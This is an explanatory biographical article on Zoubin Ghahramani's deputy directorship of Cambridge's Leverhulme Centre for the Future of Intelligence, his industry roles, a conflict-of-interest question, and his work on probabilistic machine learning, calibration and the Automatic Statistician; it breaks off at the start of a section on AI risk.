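# Zoubin Ghahramani's role at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

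## How the centre was founded and who Ghahramani was when he joined

Zoubin Ghahramani is a British-Iranian computer scientist and professor of information engineering at the University of Cambridge. In December 2015 the university named him deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a new interdisciplinary centre to study the short- and long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI). The director, Huw Price, was a philosopher, while Ghahramani worked in machine learning, in which researchers program computers to improve at a task by learning from data instead of following hand-written rules.

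The founding of CFI drew on two ideas, human-level AI and existential risk. Human-level AI would match human abilities across the full range of mental tasks. Nobody had built it in 2015, though some researchers expected it within the century. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. CFI grew out of an existing Cambridge centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

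### The competition and the Cambridge bid

Price came to Cambridge in 2011 to take up the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy. A year later he founded CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to *A Fair Go*, the University of Cambridge's profile of Price at his retirement, the idea grew from a meeting where he and Tallinn discovered a shared interest in AI and synthetic biology and the threats both might pose.

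The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports academic research, funded a second centre. In the *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), the Trust's director, Gordon Marshall, presented a new competition for research centres, each to receive up to £10 million over ten years. The Trust asked for "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" on a topic that mattered to contemporary societies. It expected the centres to mix disciplines and was willing to fund research that was "somewhat higher risk" than usual. Each British university could lead only one bid, and Cambridge's was the proposal on the future of AI.

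Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, worked on the proposal there with support from another Cambridge centre, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH). In *Pioneering intelligent futures*, Price's Cambridge college, Trinity, credited both centres with "pivotal roles" in the bid. In the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, Price said that such an ambitious proposal "could not have been achieved without CRASSH's vision and expertise". Neither he nor the college specified what CRASSH had contributed.

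On 3 December 2015, Cambridge announced a Leverhulme Trust grant of £10 million (then about $15 million) over ten years. This was the maximum the Trust had set for every centre in the scheme, though the university called the sum "unprecedented". The Trust made three other awards in the same round, for forensic science at Dundee, functional materials at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield (Leverhulme Trust, 2016).

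The $15 million grant was still a lot of money for the small field that worried about advanced AI. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) compared it with the $10 million grants programme that Elon Musk had funded that January, and put most weight on the length of the term. He thought ten years of funding would help make the subject one where talented people could expect lasting careers. He expected about ten new postdoctoral posts across several disciplines and cities.

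Some of those posts would be outside Cambridge, because the centre had three partner universities, each with its own lead:

- Oxford, under Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute
- Imperial College London, under the AI researcher Murray Shanahan
- the University of California, Berkeley, under the AI researcher Stuart Russell

A day after the Cambridge announcement, Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the funding would allow his institute to expand its research. The institute, part of the Oxford Martin School, had worked on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI for years. The centre itself would be based in Cambridge.

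### Why a second centre

Cambridge now had two centres with an interest in advanced AI, and several of the same people were behind both. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) announced CFI as a stand-alone body that would collaborate extensively with CSER. CSER studied many dangers, including climate change, disease and warfare, and its work on AI covered catastrophe and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). CFI would study only AI, but many more aspects of it.

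Ó hÉigeartaigh still put the safe and beneficial long-term development of AI at the core of the new centre, but he also wanted it to address nearer-term problems, such as lethal autonomous weapons, and philosophical questions about different kinds of intelligence. In the university's announcement, he spoke of placing CSER's concerns about high-level AI "in a broader context".

Descriptions of the centre's remit varied somewhat in breadth. The Trust and Trinity College wrote only of AI's long-term impacts, while the university's announcement covered "both short and long term". By the time the centre opened, its host, the School of Arts and Humanities, was presenting it as the first of its kind to examine risks and benefits together (University of Cambridge, 2016). Price seems to have shared the emphasis on benefits. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, written for philosophers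 of science, he gave the mission as making sure that "we humans make the best of the opportunities" of AI over the coming decades. This language is very different from talk of extinction, although the people and the worry behind CSER were still there.

Because the centre's remit included present-day technology, it also had more use for people with first-hand knowledge of that technology. Stephen Cave, who became CFI's executive director, told Armstrong (2017), in *AI*, that no discipline owned the question of AI's impact, so the centre had to bring the people who develop the algorithms together with philosophers, social scientists and legal scholars. He said that "the first step is learning how to talk to each other." Cave was not talking about Ghahramani, but his argument explains why a centre housed among the humanities would want an engineering professor in a senior role.

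### The opening and the first projects

Stephen Hawking opened the centre on 19 October 2016 with a speech in Cambridge. In the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, its release on the launch, the university said that CFI would begin with seven projects over three years, and named four of them. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* reproduced six titles from the centre's new website. The two lists overlap, and together they yield seven titles:

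- **Science, value and the future of intelligence**, on the values that scientists take for granted when they study intelligence
- **Policy and responsible innovation**, on how technologists and policymakers can work together
- **The value alignment problem**, on ways to prevent AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values
- **Kinds of intelligence**, on how the abilities of humans, other animals and machines differ
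- **Autonomous weapons – prospects for regulation**, on weapons systems that operate without direct human control
- **AI: agents and persons**, on whether AI systems could count as agents or persons, and how that would affect people's sense of what a person is
- **Trust and transparency**, on the degree to which people can find out how and why a system reached a decision, a question on which Ghahramani's research on uncertainty has some bearing

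The count matches, but the combined list may not be exactly the one the university meant. The School of Arts and Humanities also listed AI's implications for democracy among the topics of the first phase, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Completed Projects* includes "Politics and Democracy" as a separate project. The programme kept growing, and by the time Price described the centre to his fellow philosophers it had ten projects, most with at least one postdoctoral researcher.

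Only some of the programme was technical. Price's examples of work with a strong technical focus were aligning AI with human values and making machine learning systems fair, trustworthy and interpretable (so that people can understand their decisions). Projects on democracy and on the stories people tell about AI belonged mainly to the social sciences and humanities, and others fell between science and philosophy. Machine learning expertise was essential to part of the programme and useful background for much of the rest.

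### Who did what

Price was the founding director. The university's retirement profile says he "led a group" that won the grant, and the Trust listed the award under his name alone. His title became Academic Director, a post he held from the launch until October 2021, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Huw Price*.

The university's announcement names only Ó hÉigeartaigh as having developed the proposal. Others may have helped write it, and Price's "group" presumably included other people, but nobody seems to have published a list of its members.

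The executive director's job was still vacant in December 2015, when Ó hÉigeartaigh called filling it the first priority, with a start planned for the following October. The University of Cambridge's *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration* (2016), a staff notice dated 4 July 2016, announced that Cave would take the job. He had a Cambridge doctorate in philosophy and, according to the University of Cambridge's *Stephen Cave*, had spent nearly a decade at the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat before returning to writing and academic work. After he joined, Ghahramani was the only one of the three people with directors' titles in Cambridge who was not a philosopher by training.

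Ghahramani's part in founding the centre is unclear. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in December 2015 that Price and Ghahramani would lead it, and the university's announcement quoted Ghahramani as deputy director. In January his research group posted a notice, the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre* (2016), which repeated his statement. None of these sources lists him as an author of the proposal. He may have helped to write it, or Price may have approached him after the bid was finished.

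Price, Cave and Ghahramani have given no known account of how Ghahramani was recruited. Price did not mention it in the retirement profile or in his short history of the centre, and Cave did not raise it with Armstrong. Ghahramani already had his title on the day the university announced the grant, seven months before it announced Cave's appointment, so he was part of the leadership from the start.

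### Ghahramani's standing in 2015

Ghahramani earned degrees in cognitive science and in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania in 1990. He then did a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studying how the brain combines sensation and movement. His adviser was Michael Jordan, who did much to bring statistics into machine learning. In 1995 Ghahramani finished his doctorate and went to the University of Toronto to work with Geoffrey Hinton, becoming one of the few researchers of his generation to train with both men. Hinton was a pioneer of neural networks, the technique behind most of the AI advances people were discussing by 2015.

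Ghahramani was on the faculty of the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London from 1998 to 2005, and he also held a post at Carnegie Mellon University for about ten years from 2002. At Cambridge he led the Machine Learning Group, which had about 30 researchers when he wrote his university web biography a few years later. He specialised in probabilistic machine learning, which represents a system's uncertainty as probabilities and updates them as data arrive.

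The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, elected him a Fellow in 2015, some months before the CFI announcement. The citation, which his group published in the University of Cambridge's *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani elected Fellow of the Royal Society* (2015), calls him "a world leader in the field of machine learning". It gives technical reasons for his election, including his work on models that can grow more complex as data accumulate, on semi-supervised learning (learning from partly labelled data) and on active learning, where the algorithm picks the examples it most needs labelled. It does not mention the social effects of AI or its dangers.

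Ghahramani's career can fairly be called mainstream, in the sense that he stood near the centre of his profession. He had been programme or general chair of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2007 and 2011, and of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in 2013 and 2014. These were the field's two main conferences, and their chairs oversee the choice of papers or run the whole event. In 2013 Google gave him $750,000 for the Automatic Statistician, a project to automate data analysis.

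Nothing in Ghahramani's record comes from the study of existential risk, the field in which Bostrom and CSER had made their names. He was the AI specialist in the Cambridge leadership, while Russell and Shanahan, also AI specialists, led two of the partner sites. At the time, people who worked on AI safety were seeking a hearing in his part of AI. In the post announcing the grant, Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned that several of them were organising a symposium on the impacts and future of AI for the following week. They were to hold it at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, where Ghahramani had been a chair the year before.

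## What the deputy director's post was and how long he held it

Ghahramani had the title of deputy director from the day Cambridge announced the centre and still had it while working for Uber in San Francisco. The centre seems never to have published a description of the job or the date he left it. The evidence is a few dated notices from his first year and a larger number of undated staff biographies.

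### The title and the launch

The University of Cambridge gave Ghahramani's title as Deputy Director in its announcement, as did his research group in a notice of 4 January 2016. The group used the title again on 26 October in the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre* (2016), and added that he had introduced Stephen Hawking's speech at the launch on 19 October.

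Other accounts of the launch don't mention him. The University of Cambridge's press release quoted Price, Hawking and Margaret Boden, an AI pioneer on the centre's advisory board. The Long and Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016), a magazine report from the next day, described Price and Cave as leading the centre's researchers. Reporters often ignore deputies, so this may mean little. Still, the university had quoted Ghahramani alongside Price ten months earlier, and by the launch Cave had taken that place.

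Some Cambridge pages call Ghahramani "Deputy Academic Director" instead. The two titles almost certainly refer to one post, because the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery's *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani*, a staff profile from before his move to Uber, uses both. His title probably changed to match Price's, which went from "Director" in December 2015 to "Academic Director" by the launch, when Cave had arrived as Executive Director. If so, Ghahramani was Price's deputy and not Cave's.

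How the two directors divided the work also has to be inferred. The advertisement for Cave's job, the University of Cambridge's *Senior Research Associate*, described a full-time post with a key role in developing the centre's research and collaborations. A later Cambridge centre, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, also had an academic and an executive director, and the university gave the executive director day-to-day responsibility for operations, recruitment, the delivery of research and the management of junior staff. If CFI worked the same way, Cave ran the centre from day to day while Price set its academic direction, and Ghahramani helped Price, presumably on the technical side.

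In 2016, the centre and Ghahramani's group jointly advertised a three-year research job whose holder would belong to both (University of Cambridge, *Postdoc position to study Trust and Transparency aspects of Artificial Intelligence*). Adrian Weller led the project, and the advertisement mentions Ghahramani only as head of the group.

Ghahramani's duties and hours as deputy director are unknown, as is whether he had any say over hiring or the budget. He was probably busiest in the first ten months. Until Cave started, he and Price were the only people in Cambridge with directors' titles, and someone had to plan the first projects and find an executive director. No source records how much of that work Ghahramani did.

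### His other jobs

The deputy directorship must have been a part-time job. When the centre opened, Ghahramani was also a professor and ran a research group. He was the university's liaison director at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, and a co-founder of Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning startup.

According to Yuan (2020), he had founded the startup in 2014 with Gary Marcus, Douglas Bemis and Kenneth Stanley. He therefore already had a stake in the AI industry when Cambridge named him deputy director. He had also advised Microsoft Research Cambridge and several smaller companies, including VocalIQ, which Apple later bought.

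Uber bought Geometric Intelligence in December 2016, within weeks of the centre's launch. Marinova (2017) reported in *Uber Just Promoted This Machine Learning Expert to Its Chief Scientist Role* that the whole 15-person team moved to Uber and that Marcus became director of its new research arm, Uber AI Labs. Marcus resigned the following March, and Uber made Ghahramani its chief scientist.

Sources disagree about the date of that promotion. Some biographies date it to 2016, when he joined the company. An Axios report (2017) is filed under December 2017, but it places Marcus's departure in the previous week, so it must date from March. Uber lists its announcement under 14 March 2017, which agrees with Marinova, who wrote on Thursday 16 March that the appointment had come on Tuesday. Yuan adds that Ghahramani was co-director of Uber AI Labs before he became chief scientist.

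Axios reported that the promotion would move him from Cambridge to Uber's San Francisco headquarters. His department confirmed in *New role for Cambridge AI and machine learning expert* that he would be on leave from the University of Cambridge while he worked for Uber. He had been deputy director for 15 months, but the centre had been open for less than five of them. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected most of its research posts to begin in April 2017, so Ghahramani left just as the first researchers were due to arrive.

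Ghahramani kept the title of Deputy Academic Director after Uber appointed him chief scientist. *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani*, his profile at St John's College, Cambridge, lists both posts. So does his University of Cambridge biography, which credits him with more than 38,000 citations. Uber's announcement of his appointment gave the figure as 35,000, so someone updated the biography after he moved and kept the centre in it. The biography also describes his directorship at the Turing Institute in the past tense and the deputy directorship in the present.

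None of this shows that he did much for the centre from California. The university did not say whether his leave covered the deputy directorship, and neither the university nor Uber mentioned the centre when announcing his new job. Uber's omission is a little odd, since its announcement listed his posts at the Turing Institute, the Gatsby Unit and Carnegie Mellon.

### The conflict of interest

As Uber's chief scientist, Ghahramani led AI strategy across a company developing self-driving cars, while CFI studied how technologists and policymakers should manage AI and how far people could trust automated decisions. This was a conflict of interest, because research that led to tighter rules on AI could cost his employer money. He was also publicly committed to Uber's success, writing in the company's announcement that its mission in transport "will have a tremendous positive impact on society".

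*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, is the best-known published version of this worry, and it is about money. The Abdallas compared large technology companies' involvement in AI ethics with the tobacco industry's involvement in health research. They asked readers to imagine tobacco companies paying for most of a health policy conference. They argued that most public health academics would now find this inconceivable, because those academics accept that private funding biases research. Yet machine learning researchers work under a similar arrangement when they discuss the ethics of their own field.

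The Abdallas' argument is general and not a criticism of CFI or Ghahramani. It fits the centre rather poorly, because the core funding came from a charity, but it fits Ghahramani better. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon had all helped to fund his research, and he was a senior employee at Uber, which is a closer tie than a research grant.

In the centre's defence, it had always intended to work with companies. The advertisement for Cave's job promised "close links with industry partners in the AI field" and asked for someone who could "engage credibly" with technologists. Such a centre needs people who build AI, because outsiders can easily misjudge what the systems do and what their makers could change. Ghahramani's technical background mattered more because Cave was a philosopher and former diplomat.

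*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, gives this defence some support. Several interviewees doubted the rigour or neutrality of company research, but the researchers also stressed the value of companies' talent and their data on how people use AI. One interviewee objected to the common belief that AI labs must know what they are talking about because they employ the best scientists. The same caution applies to the defence of Ghahramani's post, since skill at building a system does not make someone an expert on its social effects.

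*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) rejects "an absolute firewall between industry and academia" and recommends stricter disclosure, covering past funding and collaborations as well as direct payments. Ghahramani did well on part of this standard. His university biography listed Uber alongside the centre and named many of his funders and the companies he had advised. But disclosure does not settle what someone with two such jobs should do when the jobs conflict, and neither he nor the centre is known to have said whether he stayed out of decisions that affected Uber.

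The need for technical knowledge is a good reason to involve people like Ghahramani, but a weaker reason to make a company's chief scientist one of the centre's leaders. A fellow or adviser can supply the same knowledge without any control over the research agenda. For example, the Royal Society lists Shakir Mohamed, a research director at Google DeepMind, as an Associate Fellow of CFI. Nobody has described the deputy director's powers, so it is unclear how much this difference mattered in Ghahramani's case. After March 2017 he was on leave and thousands of miles away, so he probably had little chance to steer the centre in Uber's favour, but he probably also contributed less of the expertise that justified his appointment.

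The centre still lets its senior staff work for AI companies. Cambridge's student newspaper, Varsity, reported in *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* that Google DeepMind had hired Henry Shevlin, one of the centre's associate directors, from May 2026. He was to study machine consciousness and relationships between people and AI, among other things, while continuing part-time at the centre.

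### When the role ended

In May 2020 Uber announced about 6,700 job cuts and said it would wind down AI Labs. Yuan reported that Ghahramani announced his departure from Uber on 1 September and joined the leadership of Google Brain, one of Google's AI research teams, later that month. He wrote on Twitter that the new job was "in addition to my ongoing academic position", presumably his professorship. Yuan's summary of his academic posts includes a fellowship at the Turing Institute but not the deputy directorship.

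The latest evidence that Ghahramani held the post may be the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani*, a profile for the Cambridge branch of ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers. It calls him Deputy Director of the centre and "Chief Scientist and VP for AI at Uber". Uber's March 2017 announcement did not mention the VP title, and ELLIS dates from 2018. The profile therefore suggests that he was still deputy director in 2018 or later, unless somebody copied the line from an older biography.

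That is a real possibility, because universities are slow to update such pages. In 2026 a University of Cambridge laboratory still had an online biography describing him as chief scientist at Uber, almost six years after he left the company. It also called him deputy director of CFI. An undated page like this can show that he held both posts at some point, but not when he left either one.

Google Research's *Zoubin Ghahramani* describes him as the head of Google Brain and mentions a prize he won in 2021, so it dates from that year or later. It includes his former posts at Uber and the Turing Institute but does not mention CFI. A shorter, more recent University of Cambridge biography also omits CFI, but it leaves out Uber and the Turing Institute too, so that omission means little. Other biographies from his years as a Google vice president say that he "served as" CFI's "founding Deputy Director".

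The past tense implies that he had left the post by then. Nobody has given a date for his departure. He may have resigned, reached the end of a fixed term or stopped using the title. His move to Google in 2020 would have been a natural time to leave, but no source connects the two.

### The centre's leadership since then

Nobody is known to have succeeded Ghahramani as deputy director. Price stepped down as Academic Director in October 2021, and a later University of Cambridge listing gives Cave's title simply as Director. The Centre's staff page has since listed a director and several associate directors, but no deputy director. The associate directors cover specific areas such as education and research partnerships, so some of a deputy's work may have passed to them.

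By 2026 the centre again had both an academic and an executive director. Cave is Academic Director and also co-directs Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the centre is now part of. The University of Cambridge announced in *Dr Rachel Adams* that Adams, the founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance, would act as Executive Director while Cave co-directs the institute.

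Her job is probably the one advertised in the University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*, which was for three days a week for one year from 1 January 2026. According to the advertisement, the executive director would lead the centre and have a key role in fundraising, conferences and teaching, sharing the work with the associate directors, the heads of the research programmes and the leaders of the partner sites at Imperial and Berkeley.

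## His work on uncertainty and the centre's project on trust and transparency

The trust and transparency project was the closest of the centre's first projects to Ghahramani's own research. He didn't lead it, but he explained the connection in *Artificial intelligence*, an October 2016 article from Cambridge's Department of Engineering. He said that a learner, whether a baby or a scientist, starts out very uncertain and becomes more certain as data arrive. He wanted machines to make clear how certain they were, and said that "when they are unsure, we want them to tell us."

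He also complained that people don't know what goes on inside the "black box" of a learning system. This is a separate problem from measuring confidence, because a system can report its confidence accurately without explaining its answer. The theory behind Ghahramani's research was about confidence, although one project, the Automatic Statistician, tackled both problems.

### How a probabilistic system learns

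Ghahramani had set out the theory a year earlier in a review for the journal Nature, *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence* (2015). He described learning as inferring plausible models to explain data. Many models can fit the same observations, so a system cannot be certain which is right. Uncertainty also comes from noise in the measurements, such as blur in an image, from the values of the model's parameters, and from the choice of the type of model, such as a straight line or a neural network. Probabilistic machine learning represents all of these kinds of uncertainty with probabilities.

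The system starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities from before it has any data. Bayes' rule converts the prior into a posterior, the probabilities after the data:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D)

Here θ is the unknown quantity and D is the data. P(θ) is the prior, and P(D | θ) is the probability of the data for a given value of θ. P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over every possible θ. When more data arrive, the posterior becomes the new prior.

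Ghahramani used the diagnosis of a rare disease as an example. Before any tests, a patient has about a 1 in 91,000 chance of having it. A symptom alone raises the chance to about 1 in 1,100, and a genetic marker alone raises it to about 1 in 1,300. With both, the chance is about 6%. The patient is still probably healthy, so a system that gave only its best guess would answer "no disease" every time, and its users would not learn that the risk had risen more than 5,000-fold.

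The 2016 article also warned that a medical system might be wildly inaccurate because it had learned from too small a sample. A simple example, not from Ghahramani's work, shows how the mathematics deals with this. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a diagnostic system is right, and starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(1,1). After *s* successes and *f* failures, it becomes Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*), with a mean of (1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*).

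- After 8 successes in 10 trials, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) is about 0.12.
- After 80 successes in 100 trials, the mean is about 0.79 and the standard deviation about 0.04.

The raw success rate is 80% in both trials, but the range of plausible true rates is much narrower after the second. If the hospital needs a system that is right at least 70% of the time, the chance that the true rate falls short is about 31% after the first trial and less than 2% after the second.

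Ghahramani offered several arguments for using probabilities. One of them, the Dutch-book argument, is that a system whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will be willing to accept a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money. He admitted that AI researchers still disagreed about how important it was to represent uncertainty fully. Neural networks were making rapid progress on speech and images without doing so explicitly.

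Ghahramani argued that uncertainty still matters when there are lots of data, because many large datasets are really collections of small ones. A hospital can have many records and still have little information about any one patient. He was more worried about computation, because exact answers require a sum over all the unknown quantities in a model. This is often too much work for a computer, so researchers have to approximate.

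### Calibration

A system can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be overconfident if its model is based on bad assumptions. Users therefore need to check its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The 2016 article described one approach, in which the machine has an internal stage that tests its certainty and reports the result.

As an illustration, suppose a system answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, a gap of 0.20. It gives the other 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right, so there is no gap. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is:

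(100/200) × 0.20 + (100/200) × 0 = 0.10

Researchers call this the expected calibration error. A low value is good, but it doesn't guarantee that the confidence scores are useful. The system in the example got 130 of its 200 answers right, so it could have reduced the error to zero by attaching 65% confidence to every answer, which wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The average also doesn't show that the whole gap here comes from the answers with the highest confidence, which people are least likely to check.

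### The Automatic Statistician

The Automatic Statistician, the project that Google had helped to fund, takes in data and writes a report on them in English. Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), Ghahramani among them, described an early version in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*. It works on time series, which are measurements taken over a period, and goes through five steps:

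1. The user supplies the data, such as four centuries of figures for the sun's output.
2. The program builds candidate models from five basic patterns: a constant, a straight line, a smooth curve, a repeating cycle and random noise. It can add or multiply patterns, or switch from one to another at a certain date.
3. It scores each candidate, keeps the best one, makes small changes to it and scores the results. It stops when nothing new improves the score or when it reaches a preset limit.
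4. It translates the winning model into English. One pattern becomes a noun and the others modify it, as in a periodic function "with linearly varying amplitude".
5. It writes a report, typically 5 to 15 pages long, with graphs, forecasts and an account of how much each part of the model explains.

The basic patterns are kernels, rules for how closely the values at two points in time are related. Each kernel defines a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible curves. The forecasts include uncertainty because the program works with a range of curves that fit the data instead of just one.

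The score in the third step is the Bayesian Information Criterion:

BIC = −2 log P(D | M) + *k* log *n*

M is the model, *k* the number of adjustable parameters in its kernel and *n* the number of data points. A lower score is better. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises complexity. With 400 data points, each extra parameter adds about 6 to the score, so it is worth including only if it lowers the first term by more than that. Lloyd and colleagues found that without the penalty the program overfitted, treating quirks of the data as real patterns.

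On the solar data, from 1610 to 2011, the program found a cycle of 10.8 years, close to the known cycle of about 11. It also found a flat stretch from 1643 to 1716, which matches the Maunder minimum, a period when sunspots were extremely rare. A rival program that searched for equations missed both. The report warned that everything after the model's first five components might be noise or "artefacts of the model or search procedure". Ghahramani's Nature review reproduced another report, on sulphuric acid data, which flagged statistically significant mismatches between the data and the model's first component.

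These warnings are close to what Ghahramani asked for in 2016, but they have gaps. In *The Automatic Statistician*, a later chapter that he also co-wrote, Steinruecken, Smith and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that the program may miss the best model because it does not search every path. The program then writes its description from the single model with the best score. If its forecasts come from that model alone, their margins of error don't account for the chance that a different model was right.

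Lloyd and colleagues gave the program the first 90% of each of 13 time series and had it predict the rest. They ran one version tuned for accuracy and another for readability, and compared both with seven other methods. At least one of the two versions was best or joint best on eight of the series. On one series, simple linear regression had less than half the error of either version. The comparison measured the size of the errors but did not test whether the program's stated uncertainty was right.

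Steinruecken and colleagues also described an experiment in which people chose between forecasts from different methods. Participants preferred the program's forecasts to those of two alternatives, and the forecasts they drew themselves were closest to the program's. This suggests that the program's models suit human intuition, though not that readers understood its reports or knew when to doubt them. The researchers accepted in the chapter that restricting the program to models it could explain might make it somewhat less accurate. They thought it acceptable to put accuracy first for a task such as reading postcodes on letters.

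### Weller's project

Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, led the Trust and Transparency project. He had previously held senior roles in finance, according to the host of his 2018 lecture, *Trust Transparency and AI*. He later became the centre's programme director for Trust and Society, according to the University of Cambridge's *Adrian Weller*. The 2016 article states that Weller worked with Ghahramani, but no source credits Ghahramani with designing or running the project.

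The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI trust & transparency* divides the project into three strands:

- **Transparency** looks for ways to make the reasons for an AI system's decisions understandable. This is hard for neural networks, which learn a task without producing a chain of reasoning that people can follow.
- **Reliability** is about systems that have to work in settings unlike the ones they trained in. The researchers hoped to find methods with guaranteed performance, perhaps with proofs of accuracy.
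- **Trustworthiness** asks whether AI systems should be able to infer people's beliefs and goals. This could help people and machines to work together, but it could also make deception and manipulation easier.

Ghahramani's research is most useful to the reliability strand, whose description mentions "scalable probabilistic reasoning". In the 2016 article, Weller said he wanted AI systems to monitor their situation and detect changes in their environment. If a system could no longer work reliably, he said it should "provide an alert and perhaps shift to a safety mode". The article's example was a driverless car that hands control to a human on a foggy night in heavy traffic. A system could do this by measuring its own uncertainty and acting when that uncertainty gets too high.

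Uncertainty estimates are less useful for the transparency strand. In a 2018 University of Cambridge article, Weller pointed out that different people need different kinds of transparency. Someone contesting a decision needs a different kind from a developer fixing a fault, and an investigation into a driverless car accident may need another. He gave criminal justice as a setting where people must be able to ask why a system reached its conclusion. A defendant who learns only that a system was 85% sure doesn't learn why it reached its conclusion, and so can't challenge its reasoning.

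### Papers from the centre

Ghahramani was still publishing under the centre's name more than a year after he became Uber's chief scientist. *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models* (Adel, Ghahramani and Weller, 2018) lists his affiliations as Cambridge, the centre and Uber AI Labs, although it doesn't mention the deputy directorship. All three authors thanked the Leverhulme Trust, DeepMind and the AI Fund for support through the centre, so the trust was not the only funder of this research.

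The paper presents two methods for making neural networks easier to understand. A network turns each image into a list of numbers that usually mean little to a person. The first method is a "lens" that converts this list into a new one, in which a particular number might track the thickness of a handwritten digit. The lens learns this conversion from a small set of images with known attributes. The conversion is reversible, so the original network loses no accuracy. The second method trains a model from the start to be both accurate and understandable, though this may make it less accurate.

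They compared the two methods with InfoGAN, an existing system, on three sets of images. Higher scores mean that the numbers have a simpler relationship to attributes people recognise:

| Images | Lens | Joint training | InfoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.2% | 89.8% | 83.3% |
| House numbers | 85.7% | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Chairs | 87.4% | 89.8% | 85.2% |

Both methods beat InfoGAN every time, but on a score that the paper itself introduced. The score rewards simple linear relationships, which both methods aim to produce. It doesn't measure whether the lens helps a person understand the network.

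The paper uses uncertainty to choose which images a human expert should label. The lens picks images for which its possible interpretations each give a confident answer but the answers differ, because labels for those images are the most informative. This resembles a technique that Ghahramani helped develop in 2011.

A second paper, *One-Network Adversarial Fairness* (Adel, Valera and colleagues, 2019), has a weaker connection to the centre. It describes how to modify existing classifiers so that they can be trained at the same time for accuracy and for fairness between groups, such as races or genders. Ghahramani and Weller were co-authors. The centre lists the paper on its website, but the paper gives Ghahramani's affiliations as Cambridge and Uber AI Labs.

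### Limits as a safety measure

Weller's alarm depends on a system becoming less confident when its surroundings change, and ordinary neural networks often don't. In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) trained several networks on a standard set of handwritten digits and tested them on digits from other sources. One small network was 99% accurate on the standard set, but only 25% accurate on another set of handwritten digits and 30% accurate on photographs of house numbers.

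The network also stayed confident. The researchers scored it by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct digit. It scored −9.6 on the unfamiliar handwriting, roughly what it would get by giving the correct digit a 1 in 15,000 chance each time. Giving all ten digits an equal chance would have scored far better, at −2.3.

Bradshaw and colleagues then replaced the network's final stage with a Gaussian process, the same tool that the Automatic Statistician uses. The score improved to −2.8 on the unfamiliar handwriting and from −4.7 to −2.2 on house numbers. Although much improved, −2.8 is still worse than the score for giving every digit an equal chance. In a deeper network, the change improved the scores but reduced accuracy on the unfamiliar handwriting from 45% to 32%. The researchers' usual settings also prevented the new version from giving any digit less than about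 a 1 in 9,000 chance, which limited how badly it could score. All of these networks were tiny by current standards, so the figures are a poor guide to today's systems.

The 2016 article opened with the death of Joshua Brown in May of that year. His Tesla, driving on autopilot, hit a lorry that had crossed the road in front of it. Neither he nor the car's sensors seem to have detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky. An alarm based on uncertainty could have helped only if the software had detected that something was wrong and the driver had been ready to take over.

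Good calibration also doesn't ensure that a system has the right goal. Ghahramani wrote in his Nature review that good decisions depend on the probabilities of different outcomes and on "their relative payoffs", but calibration concerns only the probabilities. A video site's software could predict, with perfect calibration, how likely each clip is to keep a teenager watching until three in the morning, and then recommend the likeliest one. The data would contain nothing unfamiliar, so the software would give no warning. The fault would lie with whoever made viewing time the goal, and better predictions would only make the software more effective at pursuing it. The centre had a separate project for this problem, which was about aligning AI with human values.

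## What he said and signed about the long-term risks of AI

The centre was founded partly out of fear that a very capable machine might pursue the wrong goal, and several people connected with it described the stakes in dramatic terms. Ghahramani's statements from 2015 and 2016 are milder. The best evidence that he took the long-term risks seriously is a list of principles he apparently signed in 2017 or later.

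### The voices around the founding

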